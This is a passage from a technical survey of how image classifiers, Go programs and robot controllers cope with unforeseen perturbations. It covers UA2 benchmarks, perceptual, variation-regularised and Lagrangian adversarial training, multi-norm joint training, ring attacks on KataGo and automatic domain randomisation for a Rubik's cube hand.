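The score also changed to UA2, which is simply the average accuracy over the eight core attacks, usually at a single medium size. UA2 is easier to interpret, but it no longer shows what training on each attack would achieve, so its results can't be converted into transfer shares. In a study, human raters correctly classified 91.2% of the attacked pictures and 95.4% of the clean ones, so networks have plenty of room to improve.

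An ordinary 50-layer network has a UA2 of 1.6%. L-infinity training at size 8 raises this to 10.0%, and L2 training at size 5 raises it to 13.9%. (The revision measures L2 with pixel values from 0 to 1, so size 5 is about 1,275 on the earlier scale.) Again, the training transfers, but UA2 remains low. The revision does not show whether harder L-infinity training eventually reduces transfer. UA2 rises steadily as the L-infinity training size increases from 2 to 8, but the 2019 decline became clear only at size 16, which the revision did not test.

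In Kang and colleagues' breakdown by attack, the L2-trained network's lead over the L-infinity network comes entirely from JPEG, where the two score 39.7% and 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. These results suggest a narrower conclusion than Kang and colleagues' recommendation of L2 training as the stronger baseline. The 2019 average may have a similar bias, since JPEG was one of only six attacks in it.

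The revision also compared optimised attacks with random versions of the same distortions, and the ranking of the networks reversed. On the random versions, the ordinary network scored 55.2% and the L2 network 43.2%. AugMix scored higher than both, at 59.1%, but only 3.5% on the optimised attacks.

Large modern networks did surprisingly well without adversarial training. DINOv2, a network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, had a UA2 of 27.7%, the highest in the benchmark. But the attacks on it may have been too weak. Under a standard L-infinity attack, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the limit rose from 2 to 8, while a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack cut it to zero at every limit. That pattern resembles gradient masking. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on L-infinity changes, so it is unknown how far the 27.7% would fall under better-optimised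 versions of the core attacks.

### Perceptual adversarial training

If training on one narrow family of perturbations transfers poorly, an obvious remedy is to train on a broader one. In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which allows any change that keeps the picture looking similar to the original, as measured by LPIPS. LPIPS runs both pictures through a separate pretrained classifier and compares the activity in its hidden layers. A slight warp may change many pixel values and still leave the LPIPS distance small, so the family includes warps and colour shifts as well as pixel noise.

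On a 100-category version of the revised benchmark, Kang and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for perceptual training, compared with 3.2% for an ordinary network. L2 training, the best conventional defence, had 25.0% in the full results but 22.6% in the main text, so the gain over it is 1.2 or 3.6 points, depending on which figure is used.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the perceptual family also contains much of what its developers tested it on. Good results on those tests are therefore stronger evidence of the training family's breadth than of transfer beyond it. A broad family is also hard to defend against. One perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 9.8% accuracy against a strong attack from its own training family, at half the perturbation size used in training.

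### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues keep the training family and add a penalty. Let h(x) be the features that a network computes from a picture x, and N(x) the set of allowed versions of that picture, including the original. The variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions, averaged over pictures:

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\right]$$

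Suppose the network trained on a family S and then meets a larger family T that contains S. Write L_S and L_T for its average worst-case loss on each. Dai and colleagues prove that

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

where σ limits how fast the network's output can change with its features and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The reasoning is fairly simple. The original picture belongs to both families, so the worst picture in T can't be further from it in feature space than the variation over T. If features move only a little, the loss can rise only a little.

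But the developer does not know T and can only penalise variation over S. This helps if small variation over S also means small variation over T. Dai and colleagues proved such a link between families of pixel changes for a class of linear feature extractors. They also measured one in small trained networks, but have no proof for neural networks in general. They warn that the bound can be loose.

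Their tests on CIFAR-10 are demanding because the network must classify each picture correctly under both the training attack and the new one. With L2 training alone, a network scored 0.76% against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly in different directions. Adding the penalty raised this to 34.40% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.21%. When the network had to classify each picture correctly under all of the training attack, larger L-infinity and L2 changes, StAdv and recolouring, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.33% to 11.77%.

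With L-infinity training, the penalty raised that combined figure from 2.48% to 12.59%, but clean accuracy fell by ten points. Accuracy against larger L2 changes fell slightly, from 24.94% to 24.38%. The penalty improves transfer, but mostly against StAdv, and the network still misclassifies about seven in eight pictures under at least one attack.

Adding the penalty to perceptual training also improved robustness. With a small perceptual limit of 0.5, it raised accuracy against the combined L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. With a limit of 1, perceptual training reached 27.8% without the penalty and one percentage point more with it, but clean accuracy was about 72%. On the 100-category benchmark of Kang and colleagues, combining the two methods raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from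 75.0% to 69.4%.

### A penalty in place of a size limit

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, changed the attack used in training. Instead of a fixed limit, their attack pays a price for size:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The attack enlarges a perturbation only while the added loss exceeds the penalty for the added size, which λ sets. It therefore makes large changes to images that the network classifies confidently and almost none to images that it already gets badly wrong. The attack takes five steps, about half the computation of typical PGD training.

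Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared the methods at similar clean accuracy, about 80% on CIFAR-10, so a method couldn't gain robustness just by giving up more clean accuracy. The table shows accuracy under seven perturbations that none of the four networks was trained on.

| Perturbation | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training | Lagrangian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 58.9% | 53.6% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
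| StAdv | 16.2% | 19.7% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| Elastic | 34.3% | 26.7% | 34.0% | 36.8% |
| JPEG | 38.6% | 60.1% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
| Random noise | 36.6% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Blur | 54.1% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Ten altered pixels | 47.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 63.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 55.4% |

The Lagrangian network roughly matches L2 training where L2 training was already strong, and comes close to perceptual training on StAdv. On ImageNet-100, it averaged 40.5% on eight unfamiliar perturbations, compared with 37.4% for perceptual training, 34.2% for L-infinity training and 33.4% for L2 training. The eight did not include JPEG, so L2 training's position slightly behind L-infinity training fits the explanation that JPEG accounts for much of L2 training's apparent advantage on ImageNet.

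Part of the improvement seems to come from setting a smaller perturbation limit for pictures that are hard for the network to classify. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban made this change to ordinary L-infinity training, the average on unfamiliar perturbations rose from 40.8% to 44.5%. This may also help explain why transfer declined at large L-infinity sizes in the 2019 experiments, where the training attacks allowed large perturbations on every picture, regardless of difficulty.

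The paper bases its explanation on how fast the worst-case loss grows as the size limit grows, a rate that equals λ at the best perturbation. If the rate is low, the network's loss should rise only a little when an unfamiliar attack makes slightly larger changes than the training attack did. The paper's network had the lowest measured rate, 0.38. But L2 training did better on the unfamiliar attacks than L-infinity training despite having a higher rate (0.86 versus 0.63), so the rate can't be the main factor.

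The averages also include random noise and blur, which no attacker optimised. Against a strong perceptual attack, the Lagrangian CIFAR-10 network classified 1.5% of images correctly.

### More data and more varied pictures

Two simpler changes worked about as well as the specialised methods. On a CIFAR-10 version of the revised benchmark, Kang and colleagues combined L-infinity training at size 8 with PixMix, which blends training pictures with intricate patterns such as fractals. Adding PixMix raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix without adversarial training reached a UA2 of only 15.0%.

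The other change was more data. Kang and colleagues trained on 50 million generated CIFAR-style images, a thousand times as many as in the original set. L-infinity training at size 4 on this set gave a UA2 of 51.5% with 92.4% clean accuracy. On the original images, training at size 8 gave 41.5% with 86.1% clean accuracy. The 51.5% is the highest CIFAR-10 figure in the revision's tables, just ahead of the 51.1% from a method that trains on several families at once. This training still used only L-infinity attacks, so much of that family's apparent limit may have been due to a shortage of images.

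## Training against several perturbation families at once

A developer who knows which perturbation families to expect can train a network on all of them together instead of relying on transfer between them. Networks trained on L-infinity alone do much worse when tested against several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst case over several norms than on the usual L-infinity test. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network can resist several families as well as separate networks can each resist one.

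### A task where two families conflict

They began with a simple two-class task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1)$$

The strong feature matches the label with probability p₀. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only η from zero, with the same sign as the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the noise largely cancels when many are added together.

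Suppose d = 100, η = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.95. When the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.4 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.2 to −0.2, which gives the weak features the same distribution they have when the label is −1. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.6, which doesn't change its sign. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but if it uses that budget on the weak features instead, it lowers their sum by only 2.

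| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, L-infinity 0.4 | Accuracy, L1 2 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 50.7% |

Each classifier survives one attack and fails the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a cleverer classifier can't escape this. If R∞ is the error rate under the worst L-infinity change of size 2η, and R₁ the error rate under the worst L1 change of size 2, then every classifier has

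$$\frac{R_\infty + R_1}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 also averages one half.

To see why, suppose an input's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 example whose weak features an L-infinity attack has reversed, or a −1 example whose strong feature an L1 attack has reversed. The two cases produce identical distributions of inputs, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. Answering +1 more often raises its accuracy under the L-infinity attack and lowers its accuracy under the L1 attack by the same amount, so the two accuracies always add up to 100%. Attacks tailored to the classifier could lower this total but not raise it.

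Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation families mutually exclusive on a two-class task if every classifier averages at least 50% error over the two. They prove that L-infinity noise and small rotations or translations are nearly mutually exclusive on a version of this task, where the rotation or translation attacker hides the strong feature by moving it to one of N positions among the weak ones. With 49 positions and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can keep their error below 10% on each family, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error over both, according to a numerical estimate.

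The theorem concerns one artificial distribution and doesn't prove that photographs or any other data force the same choice. The result also depends on the sizes of the attacks. In the example above, an attack with an L1 budget of 0.9 could not reverse the strong feature, so the classifier that uses only that feature would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They suspect that real networks rely on superficial statistics that share some of its properties, a hypothesis that would need experimental support.

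### The max and avg strategies

For those experiments, they extended adversarial training in two ways. Both run a separate attack for each family S₁, …, Sₙ on every training picture. The "max" strategy then trains only on the attacked version with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

$$\text{max:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{i}\; \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

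$$\text{avg:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

If three attacks on an image produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, max trains only on the third. Avg weights all three equally, so a network can lower its average loss by improving on an easy family while remaining weak against another. Training an agent on a fixed mixture of tool faults is closer to avg.

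The natural test for max is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in every family. Both strategies need about n times as many attacks as ordinary adversarial training.

### What joint training cost

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They limited perturbations to 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2.

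| Training | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, avg | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Joint training gave far higher accuracy on the union than training on any single family. The best joint network still scored 19 points below the 71.8% that a network would reach if it matched all three specialists and failed on the same images under each attack.

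The other combinations lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, max reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, against a best possible 66.2%, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of about 7.8. With L-infinity noise and rotations or translations, it reached 65.7% on CIFAR-10, against a best possible 71.0%, and 83.8% on MNIST, against 91.4%. Tramèr and Boneh put the usual increase in error at 5 to 10 points.

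On MNIST, their network trained only on L2 has a transfer share of about 0.84 to L1, and the one trained only on L1 has a share of about 0.67 to L2. The share between L-infinity and either of the others is close to zero in both directions. On CIFAR-10, the share is about 0.75 from L1 to L-infinity but only 0.25 from L-infinity to L1, and about 0.04 from L-infinity to rotations and translations. So the direction of transfer matters, and on CIFAR-10 L-infinity, the family that most developers train on, transferred less well to L1 than L1 did to L-infinity.

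It is unclear how much of the accuracy loss from joint training is unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they were large enough to fit every perturbation family there, but they lost accuracy on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they did not find features robust to both families, but a shortage of training data might produce the same pattern.

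Tramèr and Boneh also point out a solution that training did not find. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its edge. A classifier could check for these pixels and send pictures that have them to a rotation-trained network and the rest to an L-infinity-trained network. Its average accuracy over the two families would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the avg network. At least this gap of about 3.8 points therefore comes from the training method and not from a conflict in the data. However, an attacker who knew about the check might defeat it, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two specialists can end up robust to neither family.

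### Why digits were so hard

Gradient masking caused part of the MNIST failure. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, and an L-infinity attack can change each by at most 0.3. The L-infinity-trained network learned first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel rises above a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. The attack can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so the filters are a real defence against L-infinity attacks.

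An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels well past the filters' threshold, but below that threshold the filters' output stays at zero, so the gradient carries no information about which pixels to push. Under PGD, which relies on gradients, with the L2 limit, the L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on L2 attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients cut the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

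The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds. The max network kept 75.7% accuracy against L2 PGD, but 56.0% against the full set of L2 attacks. The L2 attacks used in training were the gradient attacks that the thresholds disable, so the network could lower its training loss without becoming robust. Adding a perturbation family to training therefore helps only to the extent that the training attack finds that family's hard cases.

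### Attacks that combine families

A network that withstands both L-infinity noise and rotation may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who mix two perturbation families under a shared limit. The attacker chooses a β between 0 and 1, then applies a perturbation from the first family at up to β times its usual limit and one from the second at up to 1 − β times its usual limit. For example, with β = 0.5 and the usual rotation limit of 30 degrees, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees and add noise at up to half its usual limit.

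Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing perturbations from two norm-limited families, such as L-infinity and L1. The classifier adds up weighted pixel values, so the effect of a mixed perturbation is a weighted average of the effects of two full-size perturbations, one from each family. That average can't exceed the larger of the two effects, so the attacker does at least as well using the more effective family alone.

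This argument fails for rotations and translations because their damage does not grow in proportion to their size. In the toy task, a small shift may be enough to swap the strong feature with the weak feature that does the most harm. A larger shift does no more damage, so the attacker can use the rest of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this combination is strictly stronger than either family alone, even against linear classifiers.

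They then attacked their max-trained networks:

| Data and families | Union accuracy | Accuracy under combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Although the networks had trained on both families at full size, combining smaller perturbations from both still lowered accuracy by up to 21 points. The drop is much smaller for L-infinity combined with L1. This is consistent with the result for linear models, since trained networks are often close to linear near the data.

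Attacks that mix norms can still increase the error of nonlinear classifiers. For the toy task with an L-infinity budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3, Tramèr and Boneh construct a nonlinear classifier with at most 35% error when the attacker must choose one family for each input. An attacker who may combine them can use a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to move the weak features' means to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has 50% error.

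### Later methods

In the max strategy, each attack searches only its own perturbation family. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) merged these searches into one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. At every step, MSD computes L-infinity, L2 and L1 moves, brings each result back within its own family's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from that result, so the search can switch between families.

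On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for L-infinity, L2 and L1, Maini and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, but max beat avg by 42.1% to 34.9%. MSD's lead over max depends heavily on the comparison. MSD beat Tramèr and Boneh's original CIFAR-10 networks by only 63.2% to 61.1% under roughly the test conditions Tramèr and Boneh had used. A later CIFAR-10 comparison, reproduced in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), puts max at 44.0% and MSD at 43.9%.

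MSD's clearer advantage may be that it is easier to tune. In the MNIST experiments of Maini and colleagues, only 10% of the settings they tried for max gave more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. Their results also depend on the test conditions, since the same MSD network scored 65.2% under the earlier conditions and 58.4% with more types of attack and ten random restarts.

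Other researchers reduced the computation by attacking each training example with one randomly chosen family. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, timed this on a large CIFAR-10 network. Random choice among three families took 925 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 922 for L-infinity training, and union accuracy was 45.7% instead of 9.1%. The jointly trained network was still about 4 to 6 points less accurate against each family than a network trained on that family alone.

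Croce and Hein's own method fine-tunes a network that already resists attacks in one norm. Jiang and Singh found, however, that an L-infinity-trained network loses much of its L-infinity robustness after a single pass of fine-tuning on L1 attacks. Their method, RAMP, penalises differences between the network's outputs on the L-infinity and L1 versions of images that it still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack. RAMP also runs ordinary training alongside adversarial training and keeps the parts of the ordinary weight updates that point in a similar direction to the adversarial ones.

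RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10, with 90.6% clean accuracy, by fine-tuning a very large network already trained on extra data. On ImageNet it reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for Croce and Hein's method on the same network. With a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, its best result was 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for max, a difference within the variation between runs. Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2019 therefore seems to come from larger networks and more data.

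*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) returns to specialists, combining several expert networks and using the input to decide how much to rely on each. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity is 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84% for MSD, and 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21%. These are the best joint results in that comparison, but they improve on MSD, a method from 2019, by only three or four points.

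### Transfer beyond the trained families

Joint training could also help against perturbation families it leaves out. When Maini and colleagues removed L2 from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under L2 PGD fell by about 2 points. That is nearly complete transfer, although a gradient attack on digits is a weak test.

The geometry of the families makes this less surprising. Jiang and Singh note that, at the usual CIFAR-10 limits, mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes cover most of the L2 family. If a network is close to linear and resists both L1 and L-infinity changes, it also resists their mixtures, so training on those two families is nearly the same as training on L2.

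A larger L2 limit allows perturbations outside those mixtures. Croce and Hein's method trains only on L1 and L-infinity, while max also trains on L2. Croce and Hein tested both at the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Their method had 67.5% accuracy under L2 attack and max had 66.0%, figures that Jiang and Singh quote. When Jiang and Singh raised the limit to 1.5 in their own experiments, Croce and Hein's method had 25.5% accuracy and max had 35.7%. Assuming an ordinary network scores near zero at that limit, the transfer share fell from about 1 to about 0.7.

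Jiang and Singh also tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks less like the training families: changes to a few pixels, fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warps and JPEG changes. The table gives average accuracy over the six, union accuracy, and accuracy on common corruptions.

| Training | Six attacks, average | Six attacks, union | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.9% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
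| L2 | 47.5% | 16.2% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity | 46.2% | 19.1% | 73.4% |
| Max | 49.6% | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| RAMP | 50.9% | 26.1% | 75.5% |

Joint training raised union accuracy by 5 to 7 points over training on the best single family. Average accuracy rose by less, and JPEG accounts for most of RAMP's lead over L-infinity training. Without JPEG, RAMP averages 49.9% and L-infinity training averages 48.7%. On fog, RAMP's accuracy is 40.5%, lower than that of all three networks trained on a single family.

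Adding families did not improve robustness to common corruptions either. RAMP and max both did worse on corruptions than training on L1 or L2 alone. Maini and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10-C, where MSD scored 74.2%, compared with 82.7% for L2 training alone and 66.0% for an ordinary network.

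## Go programs and robot hands meeting new disturbances

Go programs and robot controllers make hundreds of decisions in a row, and each decision changes the situation they face next. In this respect they resemble tool-using agents more than image classifiers, which make one decision about one picture. Attempts to make them robust have had quite different results for Go programs than for robot controllers.

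### A losing pattern in KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move, which is roughly the number of positions the search examines.

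In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These opponents could query KataGo's network, but in a game they could only make legal moves. The perturbation is therefore an unusual position created by the opponent's moves, rather than an altered input.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

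Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a much more serious weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. The original program still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

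The opponent plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from its games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The opponent also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

### Defences against the ring attack

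In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using positions where a ring attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original opponent, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Even without search, KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the new network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

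Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and added two of their own. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in each of which KataGo trained until it resisted the latest opponent, and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the opponent made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official run.

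The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings.

All three defended programs did well against the original opponent. Given enough search, the official networks never lost to it. The network from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against. The transformer, which had no training on ring attacks, lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against each finished defence, much as an image benchmark recomputes its attack for every network. The last column gives the opponent's training computation as a percentage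 of the defended program's.

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Official defence, May 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Official defence, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Official defence, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
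| Official defence, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Official defence, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last opponent from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last opponent from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

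When KataGo used search, the official defence cut the original opponent's win rate to zero. New ring attacks won between 47% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% before the defence, so roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement remained. The newest network lost most often, so more training of this kind did not steadily help, although the attacks and the network design also changed over that time.

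Nine rounds of training made new attacks require considerably more compute. The separately trained opponent won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training barely improved it. The last opponent trained during the rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but it had trained for about five times as long. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the defended network won only about a third of its games against the network it had started from.

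The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training the transformer received, rather than strong protection. Adapting the original opponent to beat the transformer took less computation than training the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of the two network types. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

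Most of these failures happened within one family of perturbations. The new opponents used rings of different sizes and shapes, with different stones inside them, but a person can defend against all of them in the same way. KataGo's developer made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the study, doubting that the particular variant of the ring attack means much. The results are therefore more like those of the early classifiers that resisted a one-step attack but failed against a two-step one than like those of the fog and snow tests.

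Extra search helps KataGo more against the gift attack than against the ring attacks. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing, which brings a dead enemy group back to life.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might still produce a robust Go program, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. But in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better.

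### Randomising the simulation

Robots raise a different problem. Training a robot by trial and error is slow and wears out the hardware, so researchers often train its controller in a simulation that never quite matches reality. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulation's physical properties and appearance at random, so that the real world is less likely to fall outside the training range. (Developers now vary the behaviour of language-model agents' tools in the same spirit.)

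In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used domain randomisation to train a five-fingered robot hand and the vision network that tracks the cube. Randomisation raised the network's error in judging the cube's orientation from 4.0 to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but cut it from 128.8 to 7.8 degrees on real ones, which made the network usable on the real robot.

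Choosing the ranges by hand took months of tuning, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. In automatic domain randomisation, each simulated property λᵢ, such as gravity or the size of the cube, is drawn from its own range:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L,\, \phi_i^H)$$

For the hand's controller, the range for each simulated property starts as a single value based on the real robot. The algorithm regularly sets one property to an end of its range, draws the others at random and measures how well the controller does. If average performance is above a high threshold, the algorithm moves that end outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a low threshold, the algorithm moves the end back. The simulations therefore become more varied only as the controller improves. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

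Akkaya and colleagues first tested this on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or got stuck. The table gives the average number of successes, with ten trials per controller on the real hand.

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
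| Automatic, small ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium ranges | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the ranges set by hand, so the controller in the first row was tested on the same kind of variation it had trained on. It narrowly beat the controller with large automatic ranges in simulation but did far worse on the real hand. A developer who tested only in simulation would have chosen the wrong controller, and one who picked a classifier by its score against the training attack would have made the same kind of mistake.

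These two controllers had the same training time and settings, so the comparison is good evidence that the choice of training variation matters. The other rows are harder to interpret because the controllers also differed in how much they trained. Those with small, medium and large ranges come from successive points in a single run, so the ones with wider ranges had trained for longer, and the last controller trained for months at a larger scale.

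### Gloves, blankets and a plush giraffe

To solve a Rubik's cube, the hand only had to carry out a solution that ordinary software had worked out. Akkaya and colleagues tested an equivalent task without disturbing the hand, which had to scramble a solved cube with a fixed sequence of 43 face turns and flips. Using sensors inside the cube to track the faces, the best controller completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. With cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished. The controller with manually set ranges never got halfway.

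In separate trials, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the hand could still turn and flip the cube several times under each disturbance. But they did not measure success rates, so it is unclear how much worse the hand did than usual.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the disturbances were. The training included none of these objects, but it varied friction and the shapes of the simulated parts, and a glove changes both. It also added noise to the controller's readings and used random neural networks to stand in for physical effects missing from the simulation. Some of the apparent transfer may come from similar training examples, as with the classifiers that resisted motion blur after training on shifted copies. Tied fingers are probably the disturbance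 least like anything in training.

### Adapting through memory

Akkaya and colleagues think the controller copes with new conditions because it has a memory of the current trial. It is a recurrent network, so although its weights are fixed after training, its internal state carries over from step to step and can record how the cube has responded to earlier movements. If the simulations are varied enough, no single way of handling the cube works in all of them, so training favours a controller that identifies the conditions it is in.

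They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The controller became faster during a trial, going from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4. The researchers then made sudden changes after the 10th and 30th flips:

- When they erased the controller's memory, flips slowed sharply and then sped up again, but the hand rarely dropped the cube.
- When they redrew all the physical properties at random, flips also slowed, and failures became more common than after the memory loss.
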